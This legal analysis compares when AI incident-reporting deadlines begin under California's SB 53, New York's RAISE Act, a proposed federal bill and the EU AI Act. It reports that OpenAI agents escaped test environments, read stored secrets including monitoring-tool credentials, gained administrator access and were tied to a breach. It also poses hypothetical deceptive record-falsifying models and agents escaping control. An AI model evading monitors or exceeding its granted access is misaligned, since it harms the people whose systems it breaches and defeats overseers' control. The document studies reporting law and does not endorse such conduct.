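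The synopsis is poor evidence for that. Later in the same analysis, the committee describes the same version of the bill item by item and gives the deadline as 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", so the synopsis looks like loose shorthand. Other summaries are similarly loose. A press release by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on the California Senate's website gives 15 days with no starting point. Among law firms, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* counts from "a qualifying incident", while McGuireWoods (2025) counts from discovery.

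The length of the reporting period is more informative. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says that an earlier version of SB 53 already gave developers 15 days to report to the Attorney General, when New York's bill gave them 72 hours. California's legislators later changed the recipient but kept the 15 days, five times as long as New York's period. That makes more sense if they expected developers to do much of their investigating within the 15 days than if they expected the period to start after the investigation was over.

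The committee listed other late amendments that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also called the bill's approach "very light-touch". A developer could cite these points in favour of a lenient reading, but the amendments affect which events it must report and the penalty for failing to, not when the reporting period starts.

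### How complete the first report must be

A developer that learns more after filing its initial report "may file an amended report". The drafters therefore expected some first reports to have gaps. A developer can supply the form's four required items by the fifteenth day without knowing why the model behaved as it did or how many customers it affected. In the bookkeeping case, the company could give the date, describe the falsified records, explain why they may amount to deception, and add that it is still searching its logs.

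The provision is less helpful to a developer that doubts whether an incident happened at all, because it covers new information "about a critical safety incident", which assumes that there was one. The section does not forbid a precautionary report, though, and the exemption from public records requests makes filing one less risky. Cal OES or the Attorney General may still send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets.

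The section says a developer "may" amend its report, so it creates no duty to do so. A company that files a thin report on day 15 and learns on day 30 that the problem was ten times larger can leave the report unchanged. Arnold and Llerena propose a firmer arrangement for cases in which quick reporting would interfere with containing the problem. The developer would first send a simple notice, then a thorough report once it had dealt with the incident.

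### The 24-hour deadline

The wording of the emergency deadline supports the conclusion reading more strongly than the wording elsewhere does. The deadline applies when a developer discovers *that* an incident poses an imminent risk, and it is hard to discover that something is dangerous without judging it to be. If a safety team has read an alarming preprint but has not yet worked out whether anyone is in danger, the deadline probably does not apply yet.

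The 24-hour duty applies only when the danger comes from a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights is not one until someone is injured. So if researchers publish evidence that criminals have copied a model's weights and plan to use them against a hospital next week, the duty does not apply, however imminent the attack. Only the deception category can trigger the duty before anyone has been hurt.

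SB 53 is not entirely clear on whether a developer that warns the police must also report to Cal OES. The 15-day reporting duty is "subject to" the emergency provision, and the committee's synopsis joins the two deadlines with "unless", which suggests that one replaces the other. The more natural reading is that both apply, because a call to local police would not give the state the information the act is meant to collect. A cautious developer would therefore warn the police and report to Cal OES.

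### The law in operation

The Cal OES page that links to the reporting portal doesn't say when the 15 days begin. The statute requires the form to ask for the date of the incident but doesn't require it to ask for the date of discovery. If a developer reports the January episode on 25 February, the required answers will not show whether the report is on time. The statutory list is a minimum, so Cal OES could add a question about discovery.

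The act expressly authorizes Cal OES to adopt regulations only to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead. The office could explain "discovering" in informal guidance, but a court would not have to follow it. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it need not consider the reporting trigger.

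From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual summaries for the Legislature and the governor of the incidents it has reviewed, which may include some that only members of the public reported. The statute does not require the summaries to include how long developers took to file, and outsiders may be unable to tell from anonymized totals whether a particular paper led to a report.

A late report counts as a failure to report "as required", so a large frontier developer that misses the deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The act does not add a penalty for each day of delay. Large developers also risk a penalty if they publicly deny a paper's claims, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act does not penalize a denial that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

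The question of timing could reach a court in a penalty suit by the Attorney General, or in a suit by an employee who suffered retaliation for pointing out a missed deadline. The employee, however, would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. Huo (2026) reported on 16 November, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that the Attorney General's investigation of the Hugging Face hack had already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices, an accusation about OpenAI's security rather than the timing of any report.

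### Proposals to change the reporting duty

OpenAI's August 2026 request would affect discovery more directly than the proposals that followed. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. If the law required such monitoring, a court could more easily hold that a developer had discovered whatever the monitoring should have shown. However, the proposal concerns developers' own models under development and would not obviously require anyone to read preprints.

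On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations include expanding incident reporting, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November. If losses of control became reportable even when nobody was hurt, many more outside findings would describe reportable incidents, and developers would have to decide far more often when they had discovered one.

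The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, published eight days earlier, recommended that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, goes into more detail about what a developer needs in order to discover an incident. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, hacked companies and government evaluators. It recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to attribute an agent's actions reliably. Both would help a developer check an outside finding, since a company that has deleted the relevant logs may never learn whether a paper about its model was right. GovAI also suggests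 piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences and so give them less reason to wait until they were certain.

Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that by 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the state's recommendations, and Newsom planned a further executive order to help agencies prepare for them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants to put "full incident reporting" into law. A bill passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Becerra would probably be the one to decide whether to call the session.

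## What "determination" and "reasonable belief" mean under New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is more specific than California's, which leaves open how sure a developer must be before its time to report begins. Section 1422(3) of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the final act, requires a frontier developer to report within 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A separate duty to warn an authority within 24 hours uses a third term, "discovers".

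The choice of trigger can move the deadline by three weeks. Suppose the head of safety reads the February 2027 preprint on 1 February and dismisses it as an invention. She changes her mind on 22 February, when her team finds the January episode in the company's logs. If only her conclusion counts, the report is due on 25 February. If she already had enough facts from the preprint for a reasonable belief, it was due on 4 February. The act makes no exception for weekends, so a company that reads a paper on a Friday evening could have to report by Monday evening.

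### How the two triggers fit together

A determination, in the ordinary sense, is a conclusion. The main objection in California to a trigger that waits for the developer's conclusion is that the developer could set its own deadline. New York's reasonable-belief trigger addresses that problem, so a court there can give "determination" its ordinary meaning.

The word "or" between the triggers is less clear. Read literally, a duty to act within 72 hours of one event or another lets a developer choose which deadline to meet. Under that reading, the company in the example could wait for its own determination and file on 25 February. A company facing a penalty would point out that the act does not say "whichever is earlier".

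The better reading is that the reporting period starts at the determination or the reasonable belief, whichever comes first. A developer almost always has grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal conclusion. If the later date counted, it could make almost any late report timely by delaying its determination until just before it reported. The determination trigger still has a purpose under this reading, because it covers a developer that concludes on thin evidence that an incident happened. That developer must report even if a more sceptical one would have kept investigating.

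The act doesn't specify who makes the determination, although the reasonable-belief trigger refers to what "the frontier developer" learns. The natural reading is that the developer decides, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, paraphrases it that way. A researcher's blog post declaring that an episode was a critical safety incident is not a determination in this sense. Otherwise a developer could miss its deadline because of a post it had never seen. A regulator might still argue that a finding by the state's own office is enough.

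### What a developer must learn

The reasonable-belief trigger requires the developer to have actually learned the facts, but it judges them by an objective standard. The developer need not believe that an incident occurred, as long as a reasonable developer who knew the same facts would. A credible paper that staff read and wrongly dismissed can therefore start the reporting clock. This is the sharpest difference from California, where, on the best reading of "discovering", an honest but mistaken dismissal does not start the clock.

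Under the act, the head of safety needs to learn facts that would justify believing the incident occurred, but she need not learn of the incident itself. Those facts can include that named researchers published a detailed account and that it listed request identifiers from the company's own service. A developer could argue that nobody "learns" what she disbelieves, so the head of safety learned on 1 February only that some researchers had made a claim. But she learned those facts about the account whether or not she believed it. The version of the act that the governor signed in December 2025 made the same distinction, with one trigger for learning "of the safety incident" and another for learning facts that support a reasonable belief.

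For deception incidents, the standard also weakens the defence that an undecided developer would have in California. The issue in New York is whether the facts the developer knew would have led a reasonable developer to believe that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and experts may disagree about that.

The act does not define "reasonable belief", so it is unclear how strong a developer's grounds must be. New York's Criminal Procedure Law defines a similar phrase, "reasonable cause to believe". It requires information that appears reliable and would convince a person of ordinary intelligence, judgment and experience that an offence was reasonably likely to have been committed. That is more than suspicion but less than proof. A court might apply the same test to the RAISE Act, though it was written for criminal cases.

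### Which facts in a publication would be enough

The act has no list of sufficient facts. The details that a publication might contain differ in what they help to establish.

| Detail in the publication | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named model version | The finding concerns one of the developer's frontier models | Whether anything happened outside a test |
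| Date and time | There was a particular event | Whether the account of it is accurate |
| Logs or request identifiers | The event took place on the developer's service | Whether it fits a statutory category |
| Identified victim | Somebody suffered harm | Whether the model caused the harm |
| Reproducible steps | The model can behave as described | Whether it has done so in ordinary use |

Reproducible steps count for less here than they often do in a scientific paper, because they show a tendency and the trigger requires a belief that an incident "has occurred". An engineer who follows the steps and gets the same result has good evidence about the model but no evidence of an event in ordinary use. For a deception finding, the most useful combination of evidence is probably a model version, a date and records that match the developer's own. For an injury, it is an identified victim and some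 evidence connecting the model to the harm.

A publication doesn't have to be sufficient by itself, because the trigger covers all the facts that a developer has learned. Suppose that on 20 January the company noticed an unexplained gap in its monitoring records. A short social media post with a date and a screenshot might not convince anyone else, but together with the gap, it could give this company a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. What the company learns can also weaken the case for belief, for example if it checks its logs and finds that the request identifiers in a paper don't exist.

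It also matters how much of a paper someone read. A head of safety who read only a vague summary and never opened the appendix containing the logs did not learn what was in them. A developer that wants to rely on this argument will need some record of what she read.

### Companies that do not read or do not check

Read literally, the act refers to facts the developer learns, not facts it should have learned. A paper that nobody at the company has read therefore does not start the reporting period, even if it is well known elsewhere. This means a company could reduce its reporting duties by reading less research.

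A less obvious gap in the same wording is that nothing in the reporting section requires a company to investigate a paper's claims. If a paper is only half convincing, the company has not yet learned enough for a reasonable belief, even if an hour's work in the logs would settle the matter.

Several things narrow these gaps without closing them. A court might treat a company that deliberately avoided the evidence as if it had known. Large developers must also publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. When they register, they must name a contact to receive the state's inquiries about the act. The office has no duty to pass on evidence from researchers, but if a researcher reports an incident and the office sends the evidence to that contact, the company will find it hard to argue that it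 learned nothing.

The text gives little support for reading "learning" to include what a careful company would have learned, though that reading would close the gap completely. The drafters wrote an objective standard for the belief and could have written one for the learning too. New York's act also lacks California's instruction to courts to construe the law liberally.

### Whether 72 hours invites reports of unchecked claims

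A developer might object that three days is too short to test a scientific claim. Reproducing a result can take weeks, and a company that fears a penalty may send the state every alarming preprint it reads. The office must review every incident report developers file, so many weak reports would leave it less time for serious ones. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart about the original bill, the analyst Justine Gluck similarly suggested that California's channel for reports from the public might concern developers because of unverified claims.

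The objection has some force, but the wording of the trigger partly addresses it. A bare allegation does not support a reasonable belief, and a developer need not report every claim it cannot yet disprove. The duty also covers only actual critical safety incidents, so a developer that dismisses a convincing paper risks breaking the rule if the paper turns out to be right, but not if it turns out to be wrong.

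The report also requires only four items, the same ones as California's. A company can fill them in while its investigation continues, state what it has not confirmed, and amend the report later. The report is exempt from public records requests, so filing one as a precaution does not by itself lead to news coverage. Time pressure is greatest in the deception category, where a company may be able to find the records within three days but not decide what they mean for catastrophic risk.

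Gluck's chart describes the reasonable-belief standard as "raising the bar" for reporting, but also as requiring action before anyone has confirmed harm. The second description is more accurate, because a duty triggered by reasonable belief begins sooner than one that waits for confirmation. The original bill raised the bar through a separate requirement that most incidents provide "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

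### "Discovers" in the 24-hour duty

The 24-hour period starts when a developer "discovers" that someone could soon die or be badly hurt because of a critical safety incident. Courts often presume that different words in the same section of a statute have different meanings. Under that presumption, a developer with only a reasonable belief that someone is in danger has not yet discovered the danger.

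Suppose a developer learns on Monday morning that its agent probably injured a hospital patient after escaping the hospital's control, and confirms on Wednesday morning that copies at other hospitals are about to do the same. Its report to the state and its warning to the police are then both due on Thursday morning, which is odd because the warning's shorter deadline is meant for emergencies. If reasonable belief were enough for both duties, evidence on Monday that other patients were in danger would have made the warning due on Tuesday.

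The difference in wording may be an accident. New York's drafters copied the emergency provision from California but not the trigger for the ordinary report, and the presumption that different words have different meanings is weaker when a legislature has combined text from two sources. A developer is also unlikely to regret reporting an emergency to the police too early. New York's wording doesn't reveal much about California's, since legislators in one state cannot settle what those in another meant. It does show that drafters could expressly make reasonable belief sufficient when they wanted to.

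### How the wording changed

New York's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. The compromise adopted much of California's text but kept several provisions of the original, including the reasonable-belief trigger. The trigger appears in the December version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and has no equivalent in the reporting section of California's law, SB 53.

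| | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Triggers | "learning of the safety incident", or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | "a determination", or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Reportable event | A known critical harm, or one of four kinds of incident showing an increased risk of one | One of the four categories of critical safety incident |
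| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The definition of an incident changed much more than the triggers did. The December version covered a model that acted on its own "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. Any of these counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The definition did not require anyone to have been hurt, and it did not exclude evaluations. A paper describing how strangers had broken a model's safeguards and obtained help with a biological weapon might well have described a reportable incident under that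 version, but it usually would not under the final act.

The governor's signing memo described a narrower trigger than the one the legislature later passed. As quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the memo referred to reports within 72 hours of "having made or reached the determination" and did not mention reasonable belief. The legislature then passed a text with both triggers and the governor signed it, so the better inference is that the parties had not agreed to let developers wait for a conclusion. A developer might cite the memo to argue that they had, but the memo may have been only a short summary.

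The memo also described a provision for incidents involving models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. It would have let the developer state the limits of its knowledge in the report. The final reporting section omits that provision, but nothing prevents a developer from including such a statement. Limited knowledge is likely to be an issue with outside findings about openly released models, since the developer may have no logs of a model that someone else altered and ran.

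Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that industry lobbied hard to extend the 72-hour deadline to as many as 15 days, in line with California's. Those efforts failed, although the governor obtained much lower penalties. The lobbying fits better with a deadline that both sides expected to run during a developer's investigation than with one that would start only after the investigation ended.

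The bill text is a reliable guide to the law as signed. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The Assembly's companion bill contains the same two triggers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's summary of the final act, lists them too. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the state's online code, shows the amended section in a revision dated 3 April.

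Short summaries are less reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's December alert gives New York's deadline as 72 hours after determination, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) mentions only the reasonable-belief standard. A compliance team relying on the alert might wait for a formal conclusion and miss the deadline.

### Rules, guidance and penalties

The Department of Financial Services could settle many of these questions, because section 1429 allows its new office, DIGIT, to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. California's Cal OES has no such general power. DIGIT could specify which facts support a reasonable belief, or require developers to state when they first learned of a finding. It may also consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident. A rule that replaced "learning" with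 "should have learned" would be easier to challenge, because it would change the statute's words rather than implement them.

DIGIT does not appear to have issued any rule or guidance on either trigger. The office is new, and Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire on 21 September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Its parent department already has a cybersecurity rule that gives companies 72 hours "after determining" that an incident has occurred to report it, according to *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, Big I New York's guide for insurance agents. Officials used to that wording may need to adjust to the "reasonable belief" trigger, which can apply before a company has determined that an incident occurred.

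The Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces the reporting deadline. Her new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit was still hiring in mid-November, EconoTimes reported. The unit can pursue a large frontier developer that fails to report "as required", which should include one that reports late. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The act's fine of $1,000 a day applies to failing to register or to correct false registration details, not to late incident reports. The December version also let the Attorney General seek court orders against violators, but the final act's section on violations omits that remedy.

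A case against a developer that dismissed a paper would depend on evidence of who at the company read it and what they learned. Most of that evidence would be in the company's internal messages. Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections. An engineer who wanted to give the state those messages because she thought her employer had wrongly dismissed a preprint would have to rely on other laws for protection.

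### Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois's law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It defines a critical safety incident the same way California and New York do, but those two states have different triggers for their reporting periods, so the shared definition does not show when Illinois's period begins. A report that is on time in one state may be late in another.

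Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply New York's reasonable-belief trigger across the country. A version dated 22 July would require a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours after a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The bill has no determination trigger, so a developer could not argue that it may wait until it has concluded that an incident occurred. The bill does not appear to have become law.

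The bill's 24-hour duty also differs slightly from the states'. It applies when a developer "discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk", whereas the states' duties apply when the developer discovers that an incident poses such a risk. Under the federal wording, a developer that knows of the incident but has misjudged the danger might already be late in reporting it.

Delay would cost far more under the federal bill, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If the company with the February preprint should have reported by 4 February but reported on 25 February, it could owe up to $21 million. New York's maximum for the same delay is $1 million for a first violation. The federal penalty would also apply to every frontier developer, not only large ones.

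If the federal bill passed, each state could designate it as a substitute for its own reporting rule. A developer that chose the substitute in New York would have nearly the same reporting trigger and would have to send the state copies of its federal reports. In California, the same choice would replace a deadline of 15 days from discovery with one of 72 hours from reasonable belief, so few developers would make it unless they had to meet the federal deadline anyway.

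## What "becoming aware" means under the EU AI Act

California's and New York's deadlines start when the developer discovers, determines or learns something. The EU AI Act gives no starting point for general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), which act legal quotes in full, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

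The delay still has to be measured from some point, most naturally from when the provider learns of the incident, because it cannot report a death it has never heard of. A regulator could object that the same sentence requires providers to keep track of incidents, so time lost by not looking for them is also undue delay. The better reading is that failing to track incidents and failing to report them promptly are separate breaches. But a provider that overlooked a well-known paper gains little from this distinction, since both failures breach Article 55.

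The duty covers "relevant information about serious incidents", and a credible paper about a death could be relevant information before anyone has confirmed it. The word "undue" leaves some time for checking. A provider could probably justify taking three days to match a paper to its logs, but not three weeks to agree on a press statement. No court appears to have ruled on how much delay is undue.

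### Awareness of the model's involvement

The code of practice is more precise. Under Measure 9.3 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, signatories have two, five, 10 or 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm. Each period starts when they "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". These are probably calendar days, because the code uses "business days" elsewhere.

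Suppose a hospital patient in Lyon dies in December 2026 after a dosing assistant recommends ten times the right dose. Newspapers report the death, and the head of safety at a company that has signed the code reads about it on 4 January 2027. The assistant's maker sells it under its own brand, and she doesn't know that it runs on her company's model. On 1 February, a university group posts a preprint that identifies the model from its outputs and lists request identifiers. She reads it that day, and her team matches the identifiers to the company's logs on 8 February.

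The code allows 10 days to report a death. If that period began when the head of safety learned of the death, it would have ended on 14 January, before anyone at the company could have known that the death concerned the company. Under the phrase about involvement, the period starts later. The report is due on 18 February if the company became aware when it matched the logs, or on 11 February if the preprint was enough to make it aware.

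The same paper can have different effects depending on what the provider already knows.

| What the provider knows before the preprint | What the preprint adds | Effect on the 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| A patient died after using the assistant | The assistant runs on the provider's model | They start once the provider is aware of this link |
| The assistant runs on its model | A patient died after using the assistant | They start once the provider is aware of the death and the assistant's part in it |
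| Both facts, but it blames a nurse's typing error | The model miscalculated the dose | Unclear, because the provider already knew that its model was involved |
| Neither fact | Both facts | They start once the provider is aware of both |

"Their model" covers more than the version on the provider's website. The code's glossary says that one model may have many versions, including some fine-tuned for particular purposes or connected to different tools. A provider therefore can't dismiss a paper just because the researchers studied a specialized version that the provider supplies to hospitals.

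The Hugging Face break-in raised the same issue of involvement. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI named its own models on 21 July. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Assuming the code covered these models, OpenAI's report was due by 21 July if it made the connection on 16 July, when the attack was announced, or by 26 July if it made the connection only on 21 July.

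Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to The Next Web, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents moving around the company's network, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. These warnings came before the breach, so they could not have made OpenAI aware of its models' involvement in it. They made an incident more foreseeable, but the code's deadlines run from awareness of an actual incident.

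The agents' conduct inside OpenAI is a harder case. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, OpenAI's five days to report it would have started when the company learned of it, regardless of what it knew about Hugging Face at the time.

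### Whether suspicion starts the clock

A signatory may have to report harm without proof that its model caused it. Measure 9.3 applies if the model's involvement led to the harm, or if signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. But the suspicion wording appears only in the part that decides whether a report is required, while the part that sets the deadline refers to becoming aware.

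Read literally, the measure treats doubt about causation differently from doubt about involvement. Once the company in the example knows that the dosing assistant ran on its model, it has 10 days to report, even if it only suspects that the model's answer caused the death. If it only suspects that the assistant ran on its model, it is not yet aware of any involvement, and the 10 days have not begun.

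The opposing argument is that the literal reading fits poorly with the suspicion wording. A company that suspects its model caused a death necessarily suspects that the model was involved. On the literal reading, that company has a duty to report but no deadline. The code's recitals call for interpreting it in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which early reports serve. The initial report must also describe the "material available" on the model's involvement, so the drafters expected that evidence to be incomplete in some cases.

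The literal reading fits the deadline clause better, but a signatory would gain little by relying on it. The code's general commitment on incidents repeats the Act's words "without undue delay", and a company with a reasonable suspicion already has a duty to report. If the preprint's identifiers look genuine on 1 February, the company should plan to file by 11 February even if it hasn't finished its own check.

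The head of safety might instead read the preprint and honestly dismiss it. The code refers to what signatories themselves suspect and are aware of, so the 10 days probably wouldn't start. The same is true on the best reading of California's law, but New York's reasonable-belief trigger could start the reporting period anyway. The code's phrase "with reasonable likelihood" excludes very weak suspicions, but it doesn't mean a company can be treated as having a suspicion it never had. The Act itself may be stricter, because a regulator would probably judge whether a delay was undue by what a careful provider would have done.

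The wording produces an odd result if the provider already knew its model was involved. Suppose that in early January the provider knew the assistant ran on its model but believed the hospital's statement that a nurse had mistyped the patient's weight. The preprint then shows that the weight was correct and the model miscalculated. Under a literal reading, the 10 days ran from January, so the report was overdue before the preprint appeared.

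The company's best answer is that it must be aware of its model's involvement "in the incident". An event is a serious incident under the Act only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company that reasonably believes its model played no part in causing the harm is not yet aware of the relevant incident. That is the fairer result. Measure 9.3 also has an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the code does not define.

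### What each report must contain

The initial report has seven items: the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. Signatories provide these "to the best of their knowledge" and may approximate the dates. They must note any missing information in the report. An unfinished investigation therefore doesn't justify missing the deadline.

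The code leaves the root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, until after the initial report. It does the same for patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. In the hospital example, the company could report the death on 11 February and say that it does not yet know why the model miscalculated.

While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. If it files on 11 February, the next report is due by 11 March. Both American states make amended reports optional.

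The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the company finished those steps on 30 April, its final report would be due on 29 June. The code does not limit how long an incident may remain unresolved, but the four-weekly reports continue until it is resolved.

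Outside findings can also affect these later reports. A second paper that explained the miscalculation in March would belong in the next update. The code has no express rule for reopening the file if the paper appeared after the final report, but Article 55 still requires the company to report relevant information. If researchers found similar errors at other hospitals during the first 10 days, the company could include them in its report on the Lyon death, as long as it met that report's deadline.

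A company can check an outside finding only if it still has the records. According to the code's recitals, signatories should track information in advance because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they become aware of an incident. For at least five years, signatories must keep documentation of the relevant information they gather. But if the company deleted its December logs in January, before it knew of any incident, it may never be able to confirm the preprint's findings.

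The code's list of required information does not include the date the signatory became aware of its model's involvement. The AI Office may therefore be unable to tell from the listed items whether a report is on time, and Cal OES faces the same difficulty. The Act sets no deadline in days, and the Commission's reporting template for these models cannot add one, though it does give providers a standard format.

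### Who has signed the code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on incidents. Meta declined to sign. Companies may join later.

The code's deadlines do not bind a provider that hasn't signed it. If it learned of the Lyon death and its model's role on 1 February and reported on 15 February, it would not be late merely because more than 10 days had passed. It would have to show that the two weeks were not undue delay. The Commission could point out that competitors agreed to report deaths within 10 days, which is some evidence of what is practicable. The provider could reply that a voluntary code cannot set the legal limit for companies that rejected it.

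Signatories are not fully protected either. The EU AI Office code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Its time limits are also maximums, each worded as "not later than". A signatory that had everything it needed on the first day but waited until the tenth could meet the code's limit and still, arguably, have delayed unduly.

The difference between the code and the Act may affect more companies over time. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or new providers sign the code, more companies will have only the Act's "without undue delay" standard to follow.

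### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. A model developer has this duty only if it also provides such a system. If another company builds a hiring tool on the developer's model, that company is normally the system's provider.

Article 73 treats causation and awareness separately. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

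The 15 days thus run from awareness of "the serious incident", whereas the code counts from awareness of the model's involvement. If the hospital's dosing assistant were a high-risk system, a strict regulator might argue that the 15 days began when its maker heard about the death, before the maker knew that the assistant was responsible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the article more leniently, saying that the deadlines begin once providers are aware of a potentially serious incident and have established a link to their system or see a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, a preprint that supplies the link could start the period.

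Article 73 and the code also differ in whose awareness counts. Article 73 refers to awareness by the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", the organization that uses the system. A hospital's knowledge could therefore start a deadline in some cases even if the assistant's maker knew nothing. The code has no equivalent wording for general-purpose models, so a customer's awareness does not by itself start a signatory's deadline.

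The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) repeats the Act's deadlines and states what follows once a provider is aware of an incident. It does not say how certain a provider must be before it is aware, although the EU's data-protection authorities have issued guidance on the same words. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, incorrectly describes the Commission's draft as explaining when a provider becomes aware.

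Some of its examples are still useful. In one, a provider learns that a company running essential services has officially reported a severe disruption, and that the provider's AI system caused it. If the disruption is irreversible, the provider should treat it as a serious incident. A provider can therefore become aware through someone else's report. If the provider does not yet know whether the disruption is irreversible, it should submit an initial report within the two days instead of waiting to find out.

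Under the draft, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. Indirect causes count, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A paper that shows how a system's error led to a human decision could therefore establish the causal link, even if a person made the final mistake.

Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights should be reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". If the Commission applied this standard to general-purpose models, a paper about one biased hiring decision would not describe a reportable incident, but a paper showing that an employer's system excluded women from thousands of jobs probably would. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention scale.

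Article 73 also restricts how a provider may investigate a finding. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. A provider can usually repeat a researcher's experiment on a copy, but it should not replace the faulty version before reporting.

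The Commission does not appear to have finalized the guidance. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it published the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, and it then expected the duty to apply from August 2026. A later Commission document accompanying its proposal to amend the Act listed the guidance as under preparation. Latvijas Banka's page, written after the amendment passed, still calls it a draft.

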